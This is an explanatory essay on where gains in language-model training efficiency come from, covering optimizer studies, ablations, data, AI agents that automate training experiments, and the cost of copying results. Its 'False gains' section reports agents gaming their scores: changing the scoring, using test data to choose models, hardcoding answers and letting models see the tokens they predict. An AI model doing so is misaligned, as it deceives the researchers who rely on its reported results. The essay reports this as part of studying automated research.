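McNerney and colleagues' model tries changes at random, whereas AI researchers start from a design that works, remember what failed, and have hunches about what to try next. McNerney and colleagues acknowledge that an intelligent designer should beat their model. The model also keeps the connections between components fixed, while a researcher can redesign the whole system. The biggest difference may be that every trial in the model costs the same. In AI, a trial at full size could cost as much as the final training run, so developers try most ideas on small models and hope that the results carry over.

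Research on optimizers shows how well trial and error works. An optimizer is the algorithm that calculates how to adjust a model's weights after each batch of text. The standard one, AdamW, calculates the adjustment for each weight separately, while newer ones such as Muon treat a whole block of weights as a matrix. Many papers have claimed that a new optimizer trains language models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW, but most large developers kept using AdamW.

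Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, tested AdamW and ten other optimizers on models with 130 million to 1.2 billion weights. To compare them fairly, they searched for the best settings of each one separately. They tried a list of values for one setting at a time, holding the others fixed, kept a new value if it lowered the loss by more than 0.003, and stopped when no change met that threshold. In one example, a longer warm-up (the opening phase in which the steps grow to full size) lowered AdamW's loss from 3.298 to 3.282, and a smaller batch lowered it to 3.263. Further changes barely lowered it. This search is close to the blind model with $d = 1$ and, like that model, can miss a better combination that requires two changes at once.

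The search took too much computation to repeat for every large model. Wen and colleagues therefore fitted formulas to the best settings for small models and used these formulas to predict the best settings for the largest. In the one case where they checked a prediction against a full search, the predicted settings gave a loss within 0.003 of the best.

Much of the advantage that earlier papers had reported for rival optimizers came from comparing them with a badly tuned AdamW. Several papers had used GPT-3's settings for their AdamW baseline, and adjusting only the learning rate (the size of each step) made AdamW up to twice as fast. No rival was more than 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW. For models with 1.2 billion weights, the best rivals were only about 1.1 times as fast, and an extrapolation to 7 billion weights put Muon slightly behind AdamW.

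Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, attributed this disappointing result to the way researchers had carried settings from small models to large ones. They tuned each optimizer on a model with 190 million weights, then scaled the learning rate by a rule that comes from the mathematics of very wide networks. They also reduced weight decay, which steadily pulls the weights towards zero, in proportion to the network's width. Muon and two similar optimizers then stayed about 1.4 times as efficient as AdamW up to 1.4 billion weights, but this advantage quickly disappeared with the wrong scaling.

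*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (Wen, Dang and colleagues, June 2026) reported another fix, which holds the overall size of each weight matrix constant. With it, Muon kept an advantage of 20 to 30% at 1.2 billion weights. Both fixes drew on theory, which fits poorly with the claim that AI improves without it. But people outside a small group of experts can use them too. Qiu and colleagues describe their derivations as a few lines each, and they published their code.

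Small differences in these tests matter because loss falls slowly as compute grows. Qiu and colleagues estimate that a 2% difference in loss can correspond to a 40% difference in compute, so a slightly careless trial can easily make the worse option look better.

Careful trials can also produce conflicting results. Another team compared optimizers at about the same time and found that two others outperformed Muon. Wen and colleagues think this is largely because that team used much smaller batches, which suit a machine with a few chips, while their own experiments ran on 128. The best optimizer may thus depend on what hardware a developer owns. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) found that it also depends on which resource the developer is short of. With equal amounts of data, Muon did better in every comparison. With equal training time, AdamW did better on language, because Muon's calculations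 took up over half of the time. If the developer could try only one randomly chosen group of settings, AdamW was the safer choice. These models were small, and in larger runs a good implementation can keep the extra calculation below 10%.

Each successful trial can also make the next one harder. *The Newton-Muon Optimizer* (2026) tested a variant of Muon on a public contest to train a small GPT-style model as fast as possible. The fairest comparison was with an early record, because later contestants had tuned everything else around the original Muon, and a new optimizer would need extensive retuning to beat them. In McNerney's terms, the contestants had raised $d$, which means anyone who replaces the optimizer now has to change several other parts too.

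### How much small changes have yielded

Researchers add up such improvements using the compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times less compute a new method needs to match the result of an old one. If the old recipe needs $10^{20}$ FLOP to reach a certain loss and the new one needs $2.5 \times 10^{19}$, the gain is 4. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) gives the most quoted total. Based on records of hundreds of past models, it estimates that methods became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, with efficiency doubling roughly every eight months.

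A number like that suggests a steady stream of small discoveries that multiply each other. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, went looking for the discoveries. They trained a transformer with 3.6 million weights, replaced one modern part at a time with an older or simpler alternative, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach a loss of 5.3. (That is a poor result, equivalent to giving the right token a probability of about one in 200.)

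| Change | What the part does | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|
| Normalization before each block instead of after it | Keeps the numbers inside the network in a workable range | 1.87 |
| AdamW instead of plain gradient descent | Adjusts the weights | 1.67 |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal position encoding | Gives the model the order of the tokens | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU instead of GeLU | Makes the network's layers nonlinear | 1.17 |
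| RMSNorm instead of layer normalization | Normalizes with a simpler calculation | 1.09 |
| A different learning-rate schedule | Varies the size of the steps during training | under 1.05 |

None of these gains reaches a factor of two, and they don't multiply when combined. Gundlach and colleagues compared the modern transformer with an LSTM, the kind of network that dominated language modeling before 2017 and that reads text one token at a time. Multiplying the individual gains predicts that the transformer should be 21.7 times as efficient, but the measured figure was 7.9. For four changes made since the original transformer, the predicted gain was 3.55 and the measured gain was 1.33, although another way of reading the training curves gives 2.7.

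They explain this with an analogy to cars. A Model T engine may well run worse in a modern car than it did in the Model T, because nothing around it fits. Someone who tried this swap would overestimate how much of a century's progress came from engines. Ablations have the same flaw, since they remove a part from a design whose other parts have adapted to it. This is more evidence that the parts of a language model are not very separable.

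Even with generous estimates from other research included for better data, better ways of cutting text into tokens, and mixture-of-experts models (which use only some of their weights for each token), the total gain for small models was a factor of about 76, roughly 1/290 of 22,000.

### Two changes that grow with scale

Gundlach and colleagues' answer is that some methods give a larger gain the more compute a developer uses. They trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes and fitted a curve to the best loss $L$ that each type reached with compute $C$:

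$$L = 1.9 + A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

The 1.9 is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The exponent $\alpha$ was 0.067 for LSTMs and 0.093 for modern transformers, so transformers improve faster as compute grows. To match an LSTM trained with compute $C$, a transformer needs compute proportional to $C^{0.067/0.093}$, or about $C^{0.72}$. The efficiency gain therefore grows as $C^{0.28}$, nearly doubling with every tenfold increase in $C$. When Gundlach and colleagues ran the same test on the original and the modern transformer, the exponents were nearly equal.

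The other change whose effect grows with scale is in how developers divide compute between a larger model and more training text. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most of it into the model. With a hundred times more compute, their rule makes the model about 29 times larger and uses only 3.5 times more text. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues showed with their Chinchilla model that both should grow equally, in this case by a factor of ten each. The earlier rule was wrong partly because Kaplan's team derived it from models that were too small. Following it wasted little compute at modest budgets but much more at large ones.

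Extrapolated to the compute of notable models in 2023, about $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, the gains since the LSTM look like this:

| Source | Gain | Share of the total, on a log scale |
|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to a transformer sized by Kaplan's rule | 352 | 72% |
| From Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7 | 16% |
| Everything else, including mixture of experts | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360 | 100% |

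Two changes make up 88% of the reconstructed progress. (Gains multiply, so the shares are calculated from their logarithms, which add up.) The total is still 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues estimated. Better data, better tokenization and many smaller ideas could explain the gap, or one of the estimates could be wrong.

Both are shaky. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho concedes that the 2024 analysis assumed all laboratories had equally good methods at any given time, which is clearly false. A critic, Parker Whitfill, has calculated that correcting for this could reduce the estimated rate of progress by as much as a factor of nine.

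Gundlach and colleagues worked with tiny models of at most 29 million weights and had to extrapolate across about five orders of magnitude of compute. Even the $100 nanochat run was far larger than any of theirs. If the difference between the two exponents were 25% smaller or larger, the total would range from 485 to about 36,000, and another version of the same check gives 17 to over two million. The two big changes keep the majority share in all these cases. But researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and very little time on LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap with transformers.

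The share of small changes could also be lower than 12%. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies in which the advantage of mixture-of-experts models grows with compute, reaching a factor of 7 in one and 20 in the other. Gundlach and colleagues treated that advantage as a fixed factor of 2.

If most of the gain comes from a few methods that improve with scale, the apparently steady stream of discoveries partly reflects growing compute. As developers bought more compute, the transformer's lead over the LSTM kept widening, whether or not anyone had a new idea that year. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of mixture-of-experts transformers, trained with more compute each year. The models' efficiency grows by 63% a year when measured against LSTMs but doesn't grow when measured against ordinary transformers.

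### Better data

Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on training data, which is a serious omission. Millidge argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that most of the progress usually credited to algorithms comes from data. Developers have moved from raw web text to text they filter, rewrite or generate to produce the abilities they want.

Dwarkesh Patel and Han (2026) tested this in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They took one published model recipe and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained small models on different combinations of recipe and text. On ten fairly easy benchmarks, switching from the oldest text to the newest gave a compute-equivalent gain of 12.0, while switching from the oldest recipe (GPT-2) to the newest (OLMo 2) gave 3.7.

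Patel and Han also found that the two kinds of improvement hardly interact. Adding a score for the recipe to a score for the data accounted for 88% of the variation in results. If so, data and model are among the more separable parts of the design, and people can change one without disrupting the other. But their own figures raise some doubt, because they put the joint gain at 1.57 times a year, or about 15 times over six years, while multiplying the separate gains of 12.0 and 3.7 gives 44. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar shortfall among the parts of the transformer.

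Choosing training data is a very pure form of trial and error. Someone tries a filter, trains a small model on the remaining data, and checks its score. AI agents could take over this sort of work. Data selection is probably the best evidence that modest, repeated improvements have added up to something large. But that evidence comes from small models, which have little capacity to spare for low-quality data. Patel and Han suspect that large models benefit less from careful selection, and Forethought cites research in which filtering becomes harmful once there is enough compute.

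The small changes also have benefits that a count of compute saved leaves out. Several of the changes that Gundlach and colleagues list mainly make training more stable. Patel and Han think work on model design was valuable chiefly because it let developers use more compute, since long runs on many chips fail in ways that small ones don't. A new form of normalization that saves 9% of the compute in a toy model could keep a very expensive run from collapsing.

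Small changes have a respectable record. For someone with a small, fixed budget, a decade of published work has made training perhaps tens of times cheaper, and more if the data results hold up. It has not made training tens of thousands of times cheaper for them, and the 22,000 figure mostly reflects the transformer rather than tinkering.

### Whether the transformer counts as tinkering

In some ways, the transformer fits the pattern of trial and error. Its inventors had no theory predicting that it would pull further ahead of the LSTM with every increase in compute. They followed the experiment loop: they built it, compared it with what existed and kept it. They also reused earlier work. Attention, the mechanism that lets a model draw directly on any earlier token, had already been added to recurrent networks.

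But the transformer was a large change. Its inventors removed the recurrent network and rebuilt the rest around attention, which meant altering many interlocking parts at once. In the blind model, a trial with such a high $d$ almost never succeeds. Someone who improved an LSTM one part at a time, keeping only what helped, would probably never have reached the transformer, because a half-converted network could easily have been worse than either design. Trial and error showed that the transformer was good, but inventing it took an unusually good guess. On this reading, the second premise is right about how developers select ideas but doesn't adequately explain where the important ones come from.

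Perhaps the guess didn't need to be so good. Forethought imagines that nobody had invented the transformer by 2026. With today's compute, a clumsy version might be 100 times as efficient as an LSTM and a careful one 1,000 times, and nobody could overlook either. As compute grows, researchers need less judgment to recognize a method that benefits from scale.

The same argument implies that people who can afford only small trials may overlook methods that work well at large scale. In Gundlach and colleagues' small runs, the transformer's advantage was about eightfold, and they warn that other methods of this kind may look unremarkable or even harmful on a small model. Small trials can also make a method look too good. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped to pre-train GPT-4.5, on the many ideas that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Kaplan's rule was one of the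 most influential results in the field, and it took larger experiments to show that it was wrong.

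## AI agents that run the experiments

Until recently, people chose what to try next. But a training recipe is a computer program, and language models have become good at writing programs, so a language model can edit the recipe that produces language models. If it can also start the training run and read the score, it can carry out the whole trial-and-error loop by which language models are developed.

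### Autoresearch

Karpathy's *autoresearch* (2026), released in March, is small enough to show exactly how this works. It has three files that matter. One prepares the data and calculates the score, and the agent may not touch it. The second contains the model, the optimizer and the training procedure, and only the agent edits it. A person writes the third, which contains instructions in plain English. An agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex then repeats these steps:

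1. Read the instructions, the training file and the results so far.
2. Change something in the training file, such as the architecture, the optimizer or the batch size.
3. Train a new model from scratch for five minutes.
4. Measure how well it predicts validation text, which it did not train on.
5. Keep the change if the score beats the best so far. Otherwise restore the old file.

The score is the number of bits per byte:

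$$\text{bits per byte} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log_2 P_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

where $N$ is the length of the text in bytes. This is the usual training loss with two differences: the logarithm has base 2, and the sum is divided by bytes instead of tokens. A model with a larger vocabulary cuts the same text into fewer, longer tokens, each harder to guess, so losses per token are not comparable. The number of bytes stays the same however the model cuts up the text. Lower scores are better.

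The five-minute limit allows about twelve experiments an hour, or a hundred a night, on a single GPU (the type of chip developers use for training). A faster GPU processes more text in five minutes, so the best recipe may differ from one GPU to another.

*Karpathy Autoresearch Explained* reports two sessions in early March. In one, 89 experiments lowered the score from 0.9979 to 0.9773. In the other, 126 experiments in one night lowered it from 0.9979 to 0.9697, a 2.8% reduction. The agent in the longer session began by applying improvements reported from an earlier session.

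Karpathy also let a private version run for two days. *The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the agent ran about 700 experiments and found 20 changes worth keeping. Karpathy then moved the changes from the agent's 12-layer model to one with 24 layers. According to nanochat's *Leaderboard*, this cut the time needed to match GPT-2 on a machine with eight GPUs from 2.02 to 1.80 hours, about 11%. The agent had never trained the larger model, and the leaderboard uses a different test, so most of the improvement must have been real.

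Less than a week earlier, the record on the same leaderboard had fallen from 2.76 to 2.02 hours because a human user noticed that a dataset published by Nvidia worked better. That one change cut the time by 27%, more than twice as much as the agent's 20 changes together. An agent running the public version of autoresearch could not have found it, because the data are in the file it is not allowed to edit.

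### Tuning or research

Some critics told Karpathy that this was only AutoML, a family of methods that has tuned models automatically for years, mostly by random variation or simulated evolution. Karpathy replied that a language model can write any code, learn from earlier experiments and look things up on the internet.

The early results look a lot like tuning. Garry's List reproduces the changes the agent kept in one run of 83 experiments, and most of them adjust a number: a smaller batch, a longer cool-down at the end of training, a higher learning rate for some of the weights. In a later round, Karpathy told the agent to look for ideas in another public contest for training small models quickly. The agent found two additions to the architecture that helped, both devised by people in that contest, and the record fell to 1.65 hours.

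Si, Yang and colleagues studied the question in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026), two months before autoresearch appeared. In their system, a language model writes research ideas in ordinary language and turns each into code. A scheduler runs the experiments in parallel and returns the scores. In each later round, the model writes some variants of ideas that beat the starting recipe and some ideas meant to be completely different.

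On the first of two tasks, post-training a small model to solve math problems, ten rounds of search raised accuracy from 48.0% to 69.4%. The best student in a Stanford course with the same assignment had reached 68.8%. On the second task, training a small GPT to a fixed loss, the search cut the time from 35.9 to 19.7 minutes. The best entry in a public contest on the same task took 2.1 minutes, but the contestants had been building on each other's records since 2024.

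Si and colleagues also sorted the ideas into those that only changed existing settings and those that required new code. On the second task, 91% of Claude 4.5 Opus's ideas required new code. The best of these lowered the loss from 3.255 to 3.141, but the best idea that only changed settings did almost as well, lowering it to 3.147.

*Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes agents with assigned specialties, such as architecture or data, that worked from a shared record of every trial. They submitted 1,197 trials on three tasks and kept 45. They improved a heavily optimized language model by 0.81%, cut the training time of an image classifier by 4.59%, and raised the benchmark score of a 12-layer nanochat model by 38.7%.

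The last figure is less dramatic than it sounds, because the starting recipe calculated attention in a way that was slow on the machine in use. One agent noticed this and switched to a faster method, and later agents used the time saved to train on more text. Karpathy suggests a similar switch in his instructions for running autoresearch on small computers. Ning and colleagues conclude that the agents combined known techniques and proposed nothing as new as the transformer had been.

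In *Automating ML for Science*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) tested agents on problems where knowledge of another field should help. They took 20 published benchmarks from 11 sciences and gave each agent eight Nvidia H200 GPUs for 12 hours to improve on the best published model. On every benchmark, at least one agent succeeded. The average improvement ranged from 4.4% for OpenAI's Codex to 10.4% for Claude Opus 4.6, but two benchmarks accounted for over half of Claude's total improvement, and its median was 5.6%. Nearly all the gains came from standard engineering, such as larger models and different learning rates. The agents often described well-known techniques as creative ideas.

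METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, recommends using public training contests to compare agents with people, because the contests record people's progress over time. In one such comparison, summarized in backlist's *NanoGPT-Bench*, agents recovered 9.3% of the progress people had made on a months-long task, again mostly by adjusting settings.

The agents in these studies are already old by the field's standards, and a more recent one went beyond tuning. In *Athanor*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) had four copies of Claude Opus 5.5 post-train a small base model. One copy examined the answers that had run into the length limit. Of the 351 on programming problems, 331 had got stuck repeating themselves. The agent worked out that reinforcement learning wasn't fixing this because the model picked each token partly at random during training, which rarely leads to endless repetition.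 In most of the tests, the model always picked the most probable token. The agent rewrote the training code so that a quarter of the practice answers used the tests' method, and rebuilt the set of practice problems. The score rose from 49.7 to 57.3, and the other three agents adopted the new code within hours.

None of the individual methods was new, but the agent found the cause of a problem and designed a remedy, which a tuner given only scores could not have done. This is still a much smaller advance than inventing the transformer. If a few inventions of that kind produced most of the past gains in efficiency, agents like these have so far automated the work that produced the smaller share.

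### What more experiments buy

Zhou and colleagues describe post-training as climbing a hill in fog, because the scores are noisy and no formula gives the direction of the slope. Each step is also slower than in autoresearch. A typical reinforcement learning run took 1.6 hours, and testing the result took another 26 minutes.

The four agents shared a pool of results and models, and each had a machine with eight GPUs. They started from Alibaba's Qwen3-4B-Base, which has 4 billion weights, and could use public data but no other models. Over 104 hours they fine-tuned it, applied reinforcement learning, merged each other's models, and then trained the merged models on their own best answers. The average score on six tasks rose from 15.9 to 67.3, compared with 66.5 for Alibaba's own post-trained version. On a second set of tests, not disclosed to the agents, their model scored 48.2 and Alibaba's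 scored 47.9, a difference within the margin of error.

The whole campaign cost about $11,800, and most of the improvement came early:

| Spent so far | Best score | Points gained per $1,000 since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 16 | |
| $1,100 | about 50 | 31 |
| $2,400 | about 60 | 8 |
| $10,300 | 66 | 0.8 |

(These scores come from the tests that the agents used during the campaign, which allowed shorter answers than the final ones.)

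Ning and colleagues' longest run follows the same pattern. The first 200 trials produced a 0.73% improvement, and the next 700 raised it only to 0.81%. The simple model of blind tinkering predicts this, since successes become rarer as a design improves.

The Athanor agents' similar choices made it worse. Within an hour, all four had chosen the same public dataset as their main source. They examined only 43 of the 447 datasets and never ran a controlled comparison between any two. One agent later trained a new line of models on different data but dropped them when they scored lower. In the last two days, the line that led to the final model received no new training data, while the agents merged closely related models.

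Adding copies of the same agent therefore adds fewer ideas than adding people would. Si and colleagues saw something similar in January, when Claude 4.5 Opus kept finding better recipes as the search went on, while GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet stopped improving early.

Good instructions help, though. In short documents, Zhong and colleagues told agents to read the literature first, keep the GPUs busy, and check every hour whether they were just adjusting settings. Claude's average improvement rose from 10.4% to 20.1%, and Codex's from 4.4% to 8.1%. On a benchmark about electrical grids, Claude had reduced the error by 64% before the new instructions. With them, it built the training around the physical laws of circuits and reduced the error by 91%.

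Shared memory also matters. When Ning and colleagues repeated 200 trials without letting the agents read the record of earlier ones, the improvement fell from 0.73% to 0.33%, and the number of successful changes fell from 16 to 3. They ran each version only once, but the difference is large. Much of the loop's advantage over random tinkering seems to come from the agents knowing what has already failed.

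### False gains

An agent that keeps whatever scores best will also keep some lucky results. nanochat's *Leaderboard* lists seven runs of the same recipe, with scores from 0.2512 to 0.2677. Three of the seven missed the target of 0.2565.

Suppose a model can answer 70% of all questions of a certain kind, and a developer tests it on a validation set of 1,000. By chance alone, the score will typically be off by

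$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{1000}} \approx 1.45 \text{ percentage points}$$

in either direction. Now an agent tries 100 changes, and none of them makes any difference. If the scores vary independently, the highest will be about 2.5 times this far above the truth, at 73.6%. The log shows an improvement of 3.6 points. On 1,000 new questions, it disappears.

The log will also show several successes on the way there. After $k$ changes there are $k+1$ scores, including the original one, and each is equally likely to be the highest. The chance that the latest change sets a record is therefore $1/(k+1)$, and the expected number of useless changes that the agent keeps is

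$$\frac{1}{2}+\frac{1}{3}+\dots+\frac{1}{101} \approx 4.2$$

A larger validation set makes the false gain smaller but doesn't reduce the number of false successes. In practice, variants of one model tend to get the same questions right, so their scores differ less than in this example.

Training the winner again will show whether its score came from a lucky run. But a change that happens to suit these particular 1,000 questions will suit them every time, so the developer also needs to test it on questions that weren't used to choose the winner.

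Autoresearch probably produced at least one false gain. The 15 changes on Garry's List include a short warm-up at the start of training, which did not help when the agent tried it again in a later session. A particular random seed, the number that determines a model's starting weights, did not help either. An agent that tries out different seeds is selecting lucky runs without improving the training method.

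The Athanor agents noticed the problem themselves and retested 23 of their best models. For 19 of them, the first score was higher than the average of the later scores. The average difference was 0.4 points, which is tiny compared with a gain of 50 but enough to change the ranking of models with close scores. The best single score during the campaign was 66.9, above the 66.4 of Alibaba's version, but the model the team submitted averaged 66.1 over three tests.

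Prime Intellect, an AI company, told agents in about 100 runs of a training contest how much scores varied by chance, but its estimate was slightly too high. In 62 runs the agents measured the variation themselves, and these runs cluster near the top of the results. Measuring it may have helped them, or better agents may be more likely to measure it.

Agents can also raise their scores by cheating. In a pilot with the original code of 12 scientific tasks, Zhong and colleagues found severe cases in five. Agents reported only the favorable part of a test, used the test data to choose a model, changed the scoring, or wrote the answers directly into the program. In Si and colleagues' early trials, agents several times changed the attention mechanism so that the model had access to the tokens it was meant to predict. Both teams then moved the scoring to where the agents could not access it. Zhong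 and colleagues also had a separate agent inspect each run, and it found no cheating in the main experiment.

### Recursive self-improvement

Kahn reports that autoresearch attracted so much attention because it seemed close to recursive self-improvement. People use the phrase "AI building AI" for things that have quite different consequences:

| | Who chooses the next experiment | What improves | Does autoresearch fit? |
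|---|---|---|---|
| Using AI tools to build AI | A person | How fast the person works | It goes further |
| Automated experiment loop | An agent | Another model | Yes |
| Recursive self-improvement | An agent | The agent's own successor | No |

All three are forms of recursive building. The difference shows up when the loop repeats. Write $A$ for the agent and $m_t$ for the training recipe after $t$ rounds. In autoresearch,

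$$m_{t+1} = A(m_t)$$

and $A$ never changes. After 700 experiments, the agent is exactly as capable as it was at the start, while the easy improvements have run out, so progress slows. In recursive self-improvement the agent works on itself:

$$A_{t+1} = A_t(A_t)$$

Each round then has a better researcher than the last. This could offset the growing difficulty, though it might not, and the possibility arises only in this case.

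In autoresearch, the agent was a leading commercial model, and it produced a model about as good as GPT-2, which cannot do research. The agents in Athanor were also far more capable than the 4-billion-weight model they trained, and Zhou and colleagues call their experiment a weaker form of recursive self-improvement.

One of Si and colleagues' experiments came closer. They used the trial results to train the model that proposed the ideas, a Qwen model with 30 billion weights. Its ideas became better on average, but the best ones did not improve. In the small-GPT task, 51 of 128 proposals were versions of two simple tricks at the start, and 119 were by the end. The model had learned to propose ideas that reliably gave small improvements. People had designed the training method, so the model was still not designing its successor. But the experiment shows that training a model on the results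 of its own ideas can make it less inventive.

A company could also close the loop. Anthropic, for example, could use Claude to find better training recipes, train the next Claude with them, and have that model continue the search. Karpathy expects every leading laboratory to do something like this, with many agents tuning small models and passing the most promising ideas on to larger ones, while people contribute "optionally". Whether this counts as recursive self-improvement would depend on how little work people do. Karpathy admits that the task is much more complex at that scale, where the training code is far longer than the 630 lines in autoresearch, but calls the rest "just engineering". He may be underrating the difficulty, because many ideas that work on small models fail on large ones.

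### What a newcomer still needs

The hardware for a basic loop is cheap. Zhou and colleagues put the median rental price of a suitable GPU at $3.49 an hour. At that rate, 126 five-minute experiments cost about $37, plus the agent's fees. Some people have used less powerful hardware. The New Guard ran 94 experiments in about eight hours on one consumer graphics card, with a smaller model. *I Trained a Model Using Karpathy's Autoresearch* describes about 20 experiments on a MacBook Air, using simple children's stories written by GPT-4.

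More ambitious projects need far more computing power. Athanor's agents used 32 GPUs for over four days to post-train a model that is small by current standards. When Si and colleagues trained their idea-writing model on the small-GPT task, the trials needed up to 1,024 GPUs at once.

Newcomers also need an agent, which they cannot build themselves. The strongest ones belong to a few companies that sell access and can withdraw it. Price is hardly an obstacle, since agents accounted for only 9% of the cost in Athanor. Open-weight models can do part of the job. In Si and colleagues' tests, the best idea from a Qwen model raised accuracy on the math task from 48.0% to 50.2%, though GPT-5 wrote the code for it. The best idea from Claude 4.5 Sonnet, which wrote its own code, reached 60.4% with the same number of attempts.

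Agents change the skill required more than they eliminate it. Nobody has to write the training code or watch the runs, but someone has to choose a goal that a program can score quickly and make sure that a higher score means a better model. This took Zhong and colleagues substantial work. Three of their benchmarks were missing part of the training code, and two needed new validation data so that the agents wouldn't choose models by their test results. A beginner who skips such steps may log higher scores without getting a better model.

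But much of this skill can be copied. Karpathy's instructions and the documents that doubled Claude's gains are text files, and so is Athanor's code, which handles scoring, record-keeping and crash recovery. Someone who downloads them gets a good part of an experienced researcher's judgment about how to set up a loop, at least for problems like those they were written for. Zhou and colleagues predict that anyone with GPUs, access to an agent and an automatic way to score the desired behavior will be able to have a model post-trained for it. Their own agents started from a base model that Alibaba had already paid to pre-train, and learned mostly from public data that stronger models had produced.

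## Why copying a result costs less than finding it

Karpathy's agent ran about 700 experiments to find 20 useful changes. Anyone with the list can make the same 20 changes without running the other 680. Many other results in AI research are also easier to copy than to find. The Chinchilla rule took many training runs to find, but it fits in one sentence: increase the size of the model and the amount of training text in the same proportion.

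The search cost is what a developer spends on experiments to find out what works. The final training run, which produces the released model, is an additional cost. Someone who copies the result still has to pay for a final run but may avoid much of the search cost.

### How much developers spend on search

Companies rarely disclose how they divide their compute. Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, revealed part of it when they sold shares to the public in Hong Kong in January 2026. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared their figures with an earlier estimate for OpenAI. All three companies spent most of their research and development (R&D) compute on something other than final runs:

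| Company | Period | R&D compute | Share for final runs | Cost of final runs | Other R&D compute per dollar of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million | $9.40 |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million | $3.40 |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million | $7.10 |

The totals for the two Chinese companies come from their filings, but Denain and Wu had to estimate the cost of the final runs. They took the models that each company released in a period starting one quarter later, since a company pays for a model before releasing it, and converted the training compute into dollars:

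$$\text{cost} = \frac{\text{FLOP}}{\text{peak speed} \times \text{utilization} \times 3600} \times \text{price per chip-hour}$$

Peak speed is the number of operations a chip can perform per second, and utilization is the fraction of that speed it reaches in practice. Take a run of $10^{24}$ FLOP on Nvidia H800 chips, which have a peak speed of $9.89 \times 10^{14}$ FLOP per second. At 25% utilization and $2 per chip-hour, it needs 1.12 million chip-hours and costs about $2.2 million. Denain and Wu considered utilization of 15% to 35% and prices of $1.50 to $3.00 plausible for pre-training, so the same run could cost anywhere from $1.2 million to $5.6 million. They drew 50,000 random combinations of such values to see how far off their totals might be.

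MiniMax's share is especially uncertain because it depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which may have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to 12.2%, with a 90% interval from 6.4% to 23.5%. That figure is probably too low, because the total still includes the experiments for Hailuo.

The OpenAI figure is uncertain for different reasons. Epoch AI took the total from press reports about documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so the last quarter of the year was a projection. OpenAI was also spreading some research costs over "multiple years", which Epoch took to mean two. For GPT-4.5, the largest model, Epoch assumed 40,000 to 100,000 chips running for 90 to 165 days. The cost comes to about $130 million if all the low assumptions are combined and $1.2 billion if all the high ones are. Even the high figure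 is less than a quarter of $5 billion, so the finding that OpenAI spent most of the money on other things probably holds.

These are shares of spending. Final runs probably account for a larger share of the FLOP, because chips are idle more often during experiments.

### What a follower could save

If a follower could skip everything except the final runs, it would pay about a tenth of what OpenAI paid. In practice it will have to repeat some of the other work. Let $f$ be the share of the leader's spending that goes to final runs, and $s$ the fraction of the rest that the follower has to repeat. The follower's cost, as a fraction of the leader's, is then

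$$f + s(1-f)$$

With $f = 0.1$ and nothing to repeat, this is 10%. It rises to 33% if the follower has to repeat a quarter of the other work, and to 55% if it has to repeat half. A fairly small amount of repeated work therefore removes much of the saving.

A follower still has to repeat some of the work. The money OpenAI didn't spend on final runs went to search, generating training data, and models it never released. A follower can do without the unreleased models, but it needs training data from somewhere.

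A tenth of R&D compute can still cost a lot of money. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reported that Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion. If only half of this went to R&D, and a tenth of that half to final runs, a follower that skipped all the search would need about $445 million to reproduce six months of models.

MiniMax and Z.ai each put far less than half of their R&D compute into final runs, though followers that skipped the search should have put most of it there. Denain and Wu think MiniMax's higher share fits the idea that followers learn from the leaders, while Z.ai's share is much like OpenAI's. They call the evidence inconclusive because it covers only three companies, with wide error bars on each.

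The shares are also an imperfect test because they only show how a company divides its budget, and a follower that saves money by copying may spend it on its own experiments. Z.ai's whole R&D compute budget was about 1/23 of OpenAI's. Its models were weaker, so the ratio doesn't measure the saving either, but it shows that a company can spend most of its compute budget on experiments and still spend far less than the leader.

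### Papers and people

Publications are the easiest way to get someone else's results, but a paper seldom contains everything. For example, the researchers who copied GPT-3's optimizer settings avoided having to search for their own, but that search would have made their training up to twice as fast.

Researchers who change jobs can tell their new employers what the papers omit, including which ideas failed. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay on whether developers with little compute can compete, notes that researchers have moved from OpenAI to smaller companies such as Mistral. Researchers also move to the richest companies, which pay best. Junior research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there.

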